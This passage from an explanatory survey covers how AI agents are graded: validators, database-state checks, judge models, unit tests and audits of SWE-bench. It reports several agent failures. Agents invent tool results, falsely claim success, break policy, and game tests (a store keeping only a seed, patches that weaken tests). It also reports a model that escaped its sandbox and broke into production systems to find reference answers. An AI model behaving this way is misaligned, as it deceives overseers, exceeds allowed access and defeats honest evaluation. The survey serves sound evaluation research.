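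The validator can still pass a wrong answer. It pools the supported values for the whole task, so an agent that looked up two cities and swapped their temperatures could meet all four conditions.

### How the validator knows the right values

Gurram's tools are simulators, and most compute their output from the arguments, so the same call always gives the same result. When Gurram reran the successful calls to these tools, all 10,396 outputs matched the logs. The calendar was an exception because several runs shared it, so for the calendar the validator relies on the output the agent received from the correct call.

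The benchmark came with stored solutions, but 360 of the 945 that Gurram could check contradicted the user's request. The program that generated the tasks often drew a value once for the request and again for the solution, so the two might name different products. It also ignored conditions such as "if it is in stock". The validator therefore derives the required calls from the request. Scored against the stored solutions, the agents' overall accuracy would have been 27.5% instead of 46.8%.

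### Different graders on the same traces

Gurram re-scored 33,583 traces from 13 agents. Seven models had stored traces of clean runs, so the new scores can be compared directly with the loose text test and the majority verdict of three judge models. Each row covers 306 traces, except the row for o3-mini, which covers 35.

| Model | Validator | Loose text test | Three judge models |
|---|---|---|---|
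| o3-mini | 77.1% | 54.3% | 48.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.3% | 71.2% | 34.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 66.3% | 74.2% | 43.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 56.5% | 60.8% | 20.6% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 47.1% | 68.3% | 30.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.7% | 52.6% | 28.1% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 5.6% | 63.4% | 29.4% |

The validator and the text test agree on which model is better in only 12 of the 21 pairs. They differ most on Gemini-2.0-Flash, which ran no tool in 94% of its traces. The text test's references only described the tasks, so Gemini's answers could pass by mentioning the right city or event.

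Human graders had the same trouble with these references. Three annotators labelled 100 traces and agreed closely, but on the 85 that the validator could score, their majority verdict differed from the validator's 18 times. Gurram checked these 18 cases against the tool's true output and found that the validator was right in 16, the annotators were right in none, and two were ambiguous. In eight of the 18, the agent had run no tool but described a plausible result. In four others, the agent had rightly refused a request, for instance because the calendar slot was taken. The annotators marked these refusals wrong because the reference assumed that the action had happened. Only one person settled the disputes, and Gurram had developed the validator's rules partly on the same data, so the result might be less one-sided on a fresh sample.

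Gurram also used the runs with planted errors to count how often agents reported tool results without having received any. The rate ranged from 0% of traces for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B, with Gemini-2.0-Flash at 38.5%. These are lower bounds, since the counting rule found only about two thirds of the cases that a judge model flagged.

The harness caused much of this. The proprietary models produced 469 traces with no executed call. In 462 of them, the model had written a tool call and a final answer in the same output, and the harness gave priority to the answer and ended the run before the tool could start. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of its runs in this harness but in 93.5% with its native tool-call format. The simulated tools seem to matter less. Four OpenAI models attempted 80 other tasks with both simulated and real tools, and invented results in 13.8%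 of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

Gemini-2.0-Flash's 5.6% therefore reflects the harness as well as the model, and would probably be higher in a harness that ran the model's calls. The gap between the graders is stronger evidence because they scored the same traces.

### Prescribing the path or checking the result

Gurram's rule requires certain calls but allows others. A stricter check specifies the whole sequence of calls. *AgentTrustCI* (2026), a testing tool for agents written in Java, describes a product request for which the rules allow only a direct look-up. An agent that searches the catalogue before looking up the product gives the right description but fails the test. Whether the extra search is acceptable depends on what the owner of the workflow wants, and nobody can infer that from the answer.

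If a model decides which steps to require, some of the requirements can be arbitrary. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes a grader that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and predicts a plan for the task. The grader deducted 15 of 100 points from an airline agent that had reached the right end state, partly because the agent had not looked up the booking again after cancelling it. The cancellation had worked, though checking it may be a sensible precaution.

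Anthropic considers checking for a fixed sequence of tool calls too rigid, and Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* advises against it for complex tasks. Google suggests looser checks of the outcome, such as asking a judge model whether the agent's steps solved the problem safely.

Some steps matter even when skipping them doesn't change the result. Anthropic's sample checks for a refund agent require both a processed refund in the database and a call that verifies the customer's identity. If the agent skips that call but happens to be talking to the real customer, the refund record looks the same.

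A test can require such steps without prescribing a whole path by listing events that must happen and events that must not, which *ToolSandbox* (2024) calls milestones and minefields. For the London question, a milestone could be a successful weather call for London, and a minefield could be any change to the user's calendar. The agent can take any other steps, but the test author still has to think of every forbidden event in advance.

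### Comparing the database with a goal

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a test around the end state. An agent serves simulated customers of a shop or an airline. It has a written policy and tools that read and change a database. In one task, a customer returns a water bottle and wants to know how much she would save under two options. The score is

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}.$$

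The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the goal, which here means that the return of the bottle is the only change, and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required facts, in this case "54.04" and "41.64". The conversation can take any course, and the agent can look up any information.

Checking the final state only works if each task has a single acceptable end state. Yao and colleagues wrote the customers' instructions to settle every choice, such as which card should receive a refund. They ran each shop task more than 40 times with an agent, then checked the tasks with low success rates for ambiguity.

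An agent can still reach the goal by luck, which repeated runs help to expose. If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ runs of a task, the estimated chance that $k$ runs would all succeed is

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

which Yao and colleagues average over the tasks. GPT-4o solved about 61% of the shop tasks in a single run, but its average chance of solving the same task eight times out of eight was only about 25%.

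Repeating a task doesn't expose an agent that breaks the same rule every time. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could violate the policy by submitting a return without the customer's explicit confirmation and still get full marks. In the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, Rabinovich and colleagues found that 8% to 17% of the calls that changed data violated the policy even though the final database was right (cited in Im, 2026, *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*). *AppSci-Bench* (2026) reuses these airline tasks and also has a judge model score policy compliance, but doesn't count that score in the result.

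An agent can also pass by doing nothing, because the right response to some requests is to refuse. In *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026), one training method produced a model that made no changes to the database in 60 airline runs but still passed 31.7% of them. A test set therefore needs enough tasks that require a change, and the results should include the number of changes made.

Sometimes the comparison is too strict. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the stored goal. Other wrong verdicts come from errors in the benchmark's data and scoring code, such as those listed in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026).

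### Listing what changed

*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) compares the state before the run with the state after it. Its 224 tasks use copies of the workplace services Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. The harness saves every table in the service's database before the agent starts and again when it finishes. A program then lists the records the agent added, deleted or modified.

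In one task, the agent must find two copies of a file about Argentina's economic crisis of 2001, delete the misfiled copy and tag the other "Latin_America". The check consists of two assertions, one for the deleted file and one for the updated file. A further rule covers everything else. Let $\Delta$ be the set of all changes and $C$ the changes that the assertions expect or that the task's author has chosen to ignore, such as new timestamps. With $a_i = 1$ if assertion $i$ holds and 0 if it doesn't,

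$$\text{pass} = \mathbb{1}[\Delta \setminus C = \varnothing] \cdot \prod_i a_i.$$

The first factor is 1 only if no unexplained change remains. An agent that completes the task but also deletes an unrelated file therefore fails. The rule applies to partial credit too, so a run that satisfies eight of ten assertions but has one unexpected side effect scores zero.

τ-bench requires the entire final database to match the goal, so Pysklo and colleagues seem wrong to write that it overlooks changes to unrelated records. Agent-Diff's advantage is that its assertions can ignore irrelevant fields and show which requirement failed, whereas a comparison of whole databases shows only whether they match.

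The list of changes also exposes false reports of success. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to collect files in a shared hub, a new feature of Box. Without documentation, it used the wrong function, got empty responses and announced that the task was complete, even though the database contained no such hub.

But a list of changes doesn't show what the agent read. All five London answers leave the weather database unchanged, so this method can't tell them apart. It would also miss an agent that opened a confidential file, or one that made a change and then reversed it, so evaluators need the trace to catch these cases.

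### Checking the evidence

Flynt's GroundEval grades the evidence an agent used. For each question, a person reviews a contract that states which sources the agent must check and which are off limits. The contract doesn't fix an order. It covers three kinds of question:

- whether a particular person could have known something on a given date
- whether one event led to another
- whether something never happened, which the agent may claim only after searching the places where it would appear

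One question was whether Patty, who works in human resources, could have known about a design discussion. Her role gave her no access to meeting transcripts, so the correct answer was no. The agent opened transcripts anyway, saw that Patty had attended a meeting with the people involved, and concluded that she could have known. The program recorded seven access violations.

The score combines the answer and the path:

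$$S = (w_a S_{\text{answer}} + w_t S_{\text{path}})(1 - v)^2.$$

The weights $w_a$ and $w_t$ depend on the type of question. For claims that something never happened, the path counts for 70%. The variable $v$ is the rate of violations. If half of the agent's calls break a rule, the score falls to a quarter.

A weighted sum can give an agent credit even when its answer is wrong, which Gurram's rule avoids. The agent that wrongly reported that a company page was missing got an answer score of 0, but its path score of 0.273 still gave it 0.7 × 0.273 ≈ 0.19 overall. A team that uses the score to decide whether to release an agent should separately require a correct answer.

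The three detailed cases in Flynt don't demonstrate its main argument, that a true answer can rest on invalid evidence, because the agent's conclusion was wrong in all of them. A grader with the correct answer would have failed the agent without looking at the trace. The cases do show that a trace helps to explain an error. The test questions may also need revision, because on questions about causes, the same model had a lower average answer score with the company's documents (0.063) than without them (0.220).

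The contracts depend on what the software records. If a developer pastes a document into the agent's instructions, the trace contains no search for it, and the program can't check whether the agent was allowed to use it. GroundEval drafts each contract from an observed run, so a reviewer must add any necessary check that the agent skipped in that run.

### A judge model against a two-fact rule

Companies that deploy agents usually have no goal state for each conversation, so many have a judge model read the transcript. Im tested this approach on 2,160 runs of airline and shop tasks from τ²-bench, with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini as the agents. The main judge, GPT-4.1-mini, read each transcript twice without seeing the policy or the correct result. It gave the same verdict both times in 98.2% of runs, but agreed with the benchmark's state comparison in only 56.2%. It passed 929 of the 1,007 runs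 that failed the state comparison.

In one run, a customer asked to cancel a reservation that the policy did not allow the agent to cancel. The agent cancelled it anyway, the conversation ended politely, and the judge passed the run. The agent's own account can also be misleading. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), which tests whether agents follow long workplace manuals, found that at the end of nearly every failed run, the agent confidently stated that it had followed the manual, often citing the sections it had violated.

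Im compared the judge with a rule that uses only two facts, whether the task calls for a change to the database and whether the agent made one:

| | Agent changed the data | Agent changed nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Task calls for a change | Pass | Fail |
| Task calls for no change | Fail | Pass |

Two people, one of them Im, labelled 120 of the runs without seeing any grader's verdict. Among these were 11 forbidden changes. The rule caught all 11, while the main judge passed all 11, or 10 when it received the full transcript instead of a shortened one. With the policy added, it passed all 11 either way. Im then gave two stronger models the full transcripts:

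| Grader | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with the policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Two-fact rule | 0 | 2 |
| State comparison | 0 | 9 |

When given the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol caught every forbidden change but also marked most of the correct runs as failures, so its verdicts would be of little use without further review.

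Im's definition of a forbidden change guaranteed the rule's perfect result. Im counted a change as forbidden only if the annotators objected to it and the task called for no change, and the rule fails every run in which an agent changes data in such a task. A fairer test is the 53 runs in which the annotators called the agent's decision about changing data wrong for any reason. The rule caught 24 of these, the state comparison caught 40, and GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy caught 34. In most of the runs the rule missed, the agent made a necessary change with the wrong content or at the wrong time, for example by booking the wrong flight.

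To apply the rule, someone must also state whether each task calls for a change. Im suggests that companies could do this for each type of request. But an airline allows some cancellations and forbids others, so a single entry for "cancellation" would not be enough. The company would have to turn the relevant parts of its policy into code, which is much more work.

None of the automatic graders judged policy compliance well. They agreed with the human labels on 60% to 67% of runs, while a grader that called every run compliant would have reached 69%. The two annotators also disagreed about a quarter of the runs, even after agreeing on a narrower definition.

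Im also tried using a model to block forbidden changes, but found no significant reduction. In one run, the model rejected a valid order change five times because it could not confirm the order's status. The status was at character 950 of the tool's output, but the model received only the first 800 characters. It helps to check that a judge received the facts it needed before trusting its verdict.

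### Rules first, then a judge

Programs can't assess some things that matter in a conversation, such as whether the agent explained a refund clearly. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, therefore use both programs and a judge model in their benchmark, Tool-Veritas. The programs, called gates, inspect the state after each turn, checking things such as whether a file exists or an event is in the calendar. The judge then assesses only what the gates can't, including the quality of communication and compliance with policy. A run that fails a required gate fails whatever the judge decides, and the judge can also fail a run that passed every gate.

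An agent whose tool call fails can read the error message and try again before the turn ends. Tool-Veritas records whether the agent succeeded on the first try or only after a repair, so its results distinguish an agent that recovers well from one that made no mistake.

Six models attempted 70 tasks each, and experts reviewed the traces. Tool-Veritas agreed with the experts on 401 of the 420 runs (95.5%), and all 19 disagreements were false rejections. It passed none of the runs that the experts failed, but there were only 55 of these, so its true rate of false acceptances could still be about 5%. Vaghasiya and colleagues found lower agreement, between 69% and 90%, when they audited four other benchmarks, but those had different tasks and mostly different models.

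The results are mainly evidence for the gates. Of the 348 runs that passed them, 346 also passed overall, so the judge changed the verdict in at most two. We can learn little from this about how well the judge would perform on tasks where tone or policy matters more. Im's results suggest that policy compliance is riskier than tone to leave to a judge, so it makes sense to turn as many policy rules as possible into gates. For example, a gate could fail any run in which the agent cancelled a ticket against policy.

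## Testing answers that are programs

A gate can check a cancellation because the agent's action leaves a record in the database. If a user asks how to fix a bug and the agent only explains what to do, there is no such record, and a grader has to judge whether the advice would work. The task author can avoid this by asking for the fix itself. Code, configuration files and patches (lists of changes to an existing program) are still text, but a computer can run them and a check can examine the result.

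Suppose the task is to set up a display that shows London's temperature in Fahrenheit. If the model has to submit the display's configuration file instead of a description of the settings, a check can start the display with that file and confirm that it looks up London and shows Fahrenheit. The model can arrange the file in any way that produces this result.

A verdict on a program is only as reliable as the tests used to reach it. A *unit test* runs a piece of code on a chosen input and checks the result. Someone therefore has to choose the inputs and decide which results to accept.

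### A test run, step by step

SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an issue, which is a bug report or feature request that a developer has since resolved. The model gets the issue and the code as it was before the fix, and has to write a patch. Epoch AI and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describe the grading, which goes roughly like this:

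1. Set up a clean copy of the old code, with the right versions of Python and its libraries.
2. Apply the model's patch.
3. Add the tests that came with the developer's fix, which the model has not seen.
4. Run the tests that should newly pass and the tests that must keep passing.
5. Accept the patch only if every test passes.

Let $B$ be the old code, $B+g$ the code with the developer's fix, and $B+p$ the code with the model's patch. Write $t(x) = 1$ if test $t$ passes on code $x$, and 0 if it fails. The two groups of tests are

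$$F = \{t : t(B) = 0,\ t(B+g) = 1\}, \qquad K = \{t : t(B) = 1,\ t(B+g) = 1\},$$

and the model's patch passes if $t(B+p) = 1$ for every test in $F \cup K$. The tests in $F$ check that the bug is gone. Those in $K$, called regression tests, check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. An agent that changes nothing fails every test in $F$, so it can't pass by inaction, as it could on some of the airline tasks. But both groups depend on the developer's fix. If a test in $F$ passes only because of a detail that the issue never mentions, it will reject every patch without that detail.

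The clean copy matters because a test can fail on the wrong operating system or Python version even if the patch is right. The environment should also prevent the model from finding the reference solution. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro in June 2026 because some models had copied the solution from a project's change history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a more dangerous failure from July 2026, in which an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find a benchmark's reference solutions.

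### Three tests for a temperature converter

Suppose the task is to write a Python function, `to_fahrenheit(c)`, that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit without rounding. The author writes three tests:

```python
assert to_fahrenheit(0) == 32
assert to_fahrenheit(100) == 212
assert to_fahrenheit(37) == 98.6
```

One model submits `c * 9 // 5 + 32`, which is wrong because `//` rounds the result of the division down to a whole number. Another submits `c * 1.8 + 32`, which is right.

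| Input | Wrong function, `c * 9 // 5 + 32` | Right function, `c * 1.8 + 32` |
|---|---|---|
| 0 °C | 32, pass | 32.0, pass |
| 100 °C | 212, pass | 212.0, pass |
| 37 °C | 98, fail | 98.60000000000001, fail |

The wrong function passes the first two tests because 0 and 100 are multiples of five, so the division produces no fraction for the function to drop. If those were the only tests, the function would be accepted and then convert London's 18 °C to 64 °F instead of 64.4 °F.

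The third test catches this mistake but also rejects the right function. Computers store most decimal fractions approximately, and multiplying 37 by 1.8 leaves a tiny error in the fourteenth decimal place. An author whose own solution was `c * 9 / 5 + 32` wouldn't notice the problem, because that formula gives exactly the stored 98.6. The remedy is to allow a small tolerance:

```python
assert abs(to_fahrenheit(37) - 98.6) < 0.001
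```

### Tests that are too narrow

In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 SWE-bench tasks. Engineers had reviewed 1,699 candidate tasks, with three assigned to each, to remove those with unfair tests or vague descriptions. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, partly because many of the tests still rejected correct patches.

OpenAI had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% had serious flaws:

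- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required particular implementation details. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentioned. A patch that fixed the bug without creating a function of that name failed before the tests could examine what it did.
- In 18.8%, the tests covered functionality that the description left out. One developer's fix had resolved three issues in a mathematics library. The task described only one of them, but the tests covered all three.
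- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

These percentages apply only to tasks that a strong model kept failing. About 82 of those tasks are flawed, or 16% of the full 500. If nobody could solve the flawed tasks without inside knowledge, the highest fair score would be about 84%, slightly above the best model's 80.9%.

OpenAI's other reason was that models had seen some of the answers in training. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task, changing its approach over 15 turns. Each model reproduced the developer's fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. This makes narrow tests a bigger problem, because they favour models that remember the original fix. In one task, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from the software's release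 notes.

### Tests that are too weak

Weak tests are harder to notice because nobody complains when a patch passes. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites two earlier reviews. In one, a manual analysis of 251 patches by a GPT-4 agent for SWE-bench, 12.75% were wrong but passed the tests. In the other, an average of 7.8% of the passing patches from three systems on SWE-bench Verified were wrong. The benchmark runs only some of each project's tests, and according to Krentsel and colleagues, these patches failed the developers' own tests.

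*SWE-ABS* (2026) distinguishes *coverage gaps*, where the tests never run some of the code that the patch affects, from *semantic blind spots*, where the tests run the code but accept behaviour that only looks right. In the converter example, both tests with round numbers run the faulty line, so a report of which lines ran would show complete coverage.

The tests for one task in SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified, had a more obvious gap. The task was to let users of a forum program register with an invitation and no email address. Both tests supplied an email address, so neither checked the new feature. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a Claude-assisted audit of 100 random tasks, reported this case the day after OpenAI's recommendation and found that lenient tests were common.

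### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro has longer and more realistic tasks than its predecessor. On its 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken, and OpenAI stopped recommending the benchmark.

The audit began with an automated filter that examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Two separate reviews followed. In one, AI agents with access to each project's code ran tests and investigated failed attempts several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five experienced engineers examined each flagged task and formed a view before seeing the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

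Most of the defects fell into four categories:

- Overly strict tests require implementation details that the prompt doesn't specify.
- Underspecified prompts leave out requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that a developer couldn't reasonably infer.
- Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature, so incomplete solutions pass.
- Misleading prompts describe the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests. The Decoder gives the example of a prompt that called for one space when the hidden test required two.

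The reviews differed most on low-coverage tests, which the engineers chose as the main defect in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%. Roughly a quarter of the benchmark has other defects, most of which can make a correct patch fail. The best model scored 80.3%, so it passed some of these tasks anyway. It may have guessed the hidden requirements, remembered them or found the original fix.

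The true share of broken tasks could be higher than 30%, because only flagged tasks received a close review. A filter that relies partly on failed attempts may be especially likely to miss tasks with weak tests, since they produce fewer failures. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI published the findings of its two audits but not the verdict on each task. Ganhotra recommends reporting a second score, based only on the sound tasks, next to the main one, but other developers can't calculate it without those verdicts.

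The choice of benchmark can change a ranking. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro in its coding index, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points. This put it ahead of Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which scored 73.

### Code that works but isn't ready to use

Even sound tests cover only part of what a software project needs. *Research Update*, from August 2025, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared test results with human review. METR had an agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The issues had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the developers' tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

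METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of the patches and judged that none was ready to *merge*, or add to the project's main code. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but had these problems:

| Problem | Patches affected, of the 4 that passed |
|---|---|
| Agent wrote too few tests for its own code | 4 |
| Documentation missing or below the project's standard | 3 |
| Formatting or type errors | 3 |
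| Code verbose, brittle or hard to maintain | 2 |
| Main function missing or wrong | 1 |

Only the last of these is clearly a mistake that the tests should have caught. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to make each of the four patches ready, about a third of the time the original work took. The patches are false acceptances if the task was to produce a finished contribution, but most are not if the task was only to write working code.

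Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now an old model, and four patches are a tiny sample. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026) covered 296 patches written by five models. ("PR" stands for pull request, a proposed change to a project.) This time, four maintainers of the projects reviewed the patches, and METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each one.

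The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, and would have merged only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% counts as 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches had poor style, while others broke unrelated code or didn't solve the problem.

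The newest model in that study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the result may not hold for current models. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback. METR expects that better prompting could resolve many of the remaining problems.

The maintainers also checked a few patches that had failed the tests, and found valid ones for only one of 27 issues. With so few issues, the true rate could be as high as about 19%. OpenAI found that narrow tests were common, but it audited only tasks that a strong model kept failing, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

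### A database that stopped storing data

Krentsel and colleagues describe an agent that had to speed up a *key-value store*, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent's version was about six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored the values. The benchmark generated its test data from a *seed*, a starting number that always produces the same sequence. The new version kept only the seed and recalculated each value when a test requested it.

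Krentsel and colleagues trace this to two omissions. The *requirement gap* is the difference between what people want and what they have written down. Nobody had specified that the store must keep whatever values its users supply. The *model gap* is the difference between the test conditions and real use ("model" here means a model of the environment, not a language model). Real users' data, unlike the test data, doesn't follow a sequence the store can recalculate.

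They distinguish both from an *evaluation gap*, where the tests miss a violation of a stated requirement under the expected conditions. The table applies all three to the store and the temperature converter.

| Gap | Key-value store | Temperature converter | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | No rule that the store must keep users' values | No rule for what to return when a reading is missing | Change the specification |
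| Model | Test values follow a predictable sequence | Tests supply numbers, but the live weather service sends text | Make the conditions realistic |
| Evaluation | No test stores a very large value | Tests use only multiples of five | Add tests |

An objective can omit a requirement even when the test conditions are realistic. In another case, an optimiser had to balance the load among a neural network's "experts", the parts that each handle some of the input. It improved its score by sending nothing to some of them. The objective never required every expert to receive work, so more realistic inputs would not have helped.

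Unpredictable test values would have exposed the key-value store's shortcut even without a new written requirement, since the store would have returned the wrong data. But they would not have exposed other omissions. For example, a version that kept everything in temporary memory could return random values correctly and still lose them all in a power cut.

Extra reviewers may not find such omissions if they work from the same incomplete specification. An experienced engineer would probably reject a database that stores nothing, whatever its benchmark score, but Krentsel and colleagues warn against relying on an agent to apply the same common sense. The people who will use the software have to say what they expect, and someone has to test how it behaves under realistic conditions.

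### Scoring a repair by its effect

When an online service fails, an agent can write a convincing report about the cause and propose a fix that doesn't work. *Executable Ground Truth*, by Dhatri C and Yashwanth, therefore grades the fix. Its benchmark, TraceRoot, covers failures in *microservices*, small programs that together provide an online service. The agent reads the logs and edits the faulty source file. A *reproducer*, a program that recreates the conditions of the original failure, then tests the repaired system from end to end, without a judge model.

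Three models with reasoning repaired all five incidents, while three without it repaired one each. The weaker models failed mainly because they never finished, and Dhatri C and Yashwanth say a grader of written reports would not detect this. The test can't rank the three models that repaired everything, and its five incidents cover only a few of the ways a service can fail.

A single passing test may not be enough for this kind of repair. *ORCA* (2026) lists three problems that it can hide:

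- The patch applies to the code, but the service won't deploy with it.
- The patch passes only because it weakens the tests.
- The patch changes code that has nothing to do with the failed request.

A grader can guard against weakened tests by restoring its own copy of the tests before running them. The test that reproduces the bug should also fail on the old code, because a test that passes both before and after the patch doesn't show that the patch fixed anything. *Linglong Agent Service* (2026), a system that lets agents diagnose and patch running software, has the agent find or write a small reproduction of the bug that fails before the patch and passes afterwards.

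A patched file may pass every test while the live service keeps running the old code, because editing a source file doesn't change ordinary Python functions already in memory. To show that the service has recovered, the final check has to send a request to the service itself.

### Better tests and their costs

The simplest way to strengthen a set of tests is to add inputs, as long as each one could reveal a different mistake. For the converter, 37 °C is a more useful input than another ten multiples of five. Each new input needs a correct expected result, and extra runs of slow programs take time. An agent that sees its test results can also adjust its code until those tests pass. Krentsel and colleagues recommend withholding some inputs until the final evaluation.

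*Property-based tests* avoid the need to write out each expected result. The author states a rule that must hold for every input, and a program tries it on many generated ones. For the converter, raising the Celsius temperature by one degree must always raise the Fahrenheit temperature by 1.8 degrees:

$$f(c+1) - f(c) = 1.8.$$

The function that rounds down breaks this rule at every input, because the difference between two whole numbers can't be 1.8. The formula $1.8c + 30$ satisfies the rule but is wrong, so the author also needs the ordinary test $f(0) = 32$. Together, the two conditions determine the right answer for every whole number of degrees, although the program can try only some of them. For a key-value store, the rule is that reading a value returns exactly what the user last wrote. The test values must come from a source that the store can't reproduce, or the agent's shortcut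 would still work.

This method depends on finding a good rule, which takes thought, and many tasks have no simple one. If the task is to speed up existing code, the old version can supply the expected result for any input, but the new code must then reproduce the old version's bugs to match it.

Running the tests on several correct solutions helps to find tests that are too narrow. The third converter test would have failed on `c * 1.8 + 32`, and its author could have added a tolerance before grading any answers. For real software issues, a second solution can take a developer hours to write. It also helps only if it differs from the first in a way that matters, so its author shouldn't see the first. *SWE-ABS* addresses tests that are too lenient by generating plausible but wrong patches that pass the existing tests, then adding tests that reject them.

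Human review can find problems that nobody thought to test, but it is slow. OpenAI's July audit had five engineers review each of 286 tasks, which took 1,430 reviews. A smaller team can review a random sample, as long as it includes both patches that failed and patches that passed. Reviewers need the failed patches to find tests that are too narrow, and they can find tests that are too weak only by checking patches that passed.

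## Checking claims in prose against databases and calculations

Many answers have to stay in prose. A traveller who asks about the weather wants a sentence, which can't be run and tested like code. But prose often contains statements that a program can check one at a time. The program has to find each statement, work out what it is about, look up or calculate the right value, and check whether the stated value is within a tolerance of it. It should also list any statements it couldn't check.

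Suppose the weather agent writes:

> London will reach 64.4 °F on 14 May, 2 degrees warmer than Manchester. It will be the city's warmest 14 May since 2019, and ideal weather for a walk.

The tool lists highs of 18 °C for London and 16 °C for Manchester, and holds no past records. With a tolerance of one degree, the check gives these results:

| Claim | Reference | Result |
|---|---|---|
| London's high is 64.4 °F | 18 × 9/5 + 32 = 64.4 °F | Pass |
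| London is 2 °F warmer than Manchester | (18 − 16) × 9/5 = 3.6 °F | Fail |
| This is London's warmest 14 May since 2019 | The tool has no past records | Not checked |
| The weather is ideal for a walk | None exists | No lookup can settle it |

The agent subtracted the two Celsius figures but did not convert the difference to Fahrenheit. A careless checker could also get the conversion wrong by adding 32, which is correct for a temperature but not for a difference between two temperatures.

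### Extracting the claims

A language model often extracts the claims, and it may correct an error before the claim is checked. If it changes an incorrect "2 degrees" to "3.6 degrees", the wrong answer passes. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) therefore prompts the model to copy each claim exactly, however implausible it looks. The method also limits extraction to four claims per sentence and ten in total, so some claims in a long answer may go unchecked.

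Even an exactly copied phrase can be impossible to check on its own. For example, "the city's warmest 14 May" doesn't name the city. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) has a model select the checkable part of a sentence, add the missing context and then split it into separate claims. The model can also reply that the sentence contains no verifiable claim, or that it can't make the sentence self-contained, which is better than guessing which city the writer meant.

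Not every sentence makes a claim, and *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that treating them all as checkable can unfairly penalise a model for giving examples or hypothetical cases. Checkable claims are difficult to tell apart from other sentences, even with background information. The detectors in *ContextClaim* (2026) receive Wikipedia text about the people and places a sentence names. In the error analysis, 27% of the sentences they wrongly labelled checkable were opinions or calls to action that mentioned something real, and 14% of the checkable claims they missed were expressed in a metaphor.

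### A verifier for chemistry and materials

Polat, Kurban and colleagues built a verifier for facts about molecules and crystals (*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, 2026). They used 528 prompts to ask for facts such as a compound's molecular formula, a crystal's *space group* (a classification of its symmetry) or a material's *formation energy* (the energy change when it forms from its elements). Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B answered each prompt three times.

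The verifier extracts values with fixed text patterns instead of a language model. It assigns each value to the nearest named substance and matches only whole words, so that it doesn't find "benzene" inside "nitrobenzene". It then tries the cheapest check first:

1. **Syntax.** Is the formula or structure written in a valid way?
2. **Identity.** Does the formula match the compound's entry in PubChem, a public database of chemicals? Does the space group match the named crystal?
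3. **Tabulated property.** Is the number close to the one in the Materials Project, a database of calculated material properties, or in CCCBDB, a US government database of molecular properties?
4. **Simulation.** If no table has the value, what does a quantum-mechanical calculation give?

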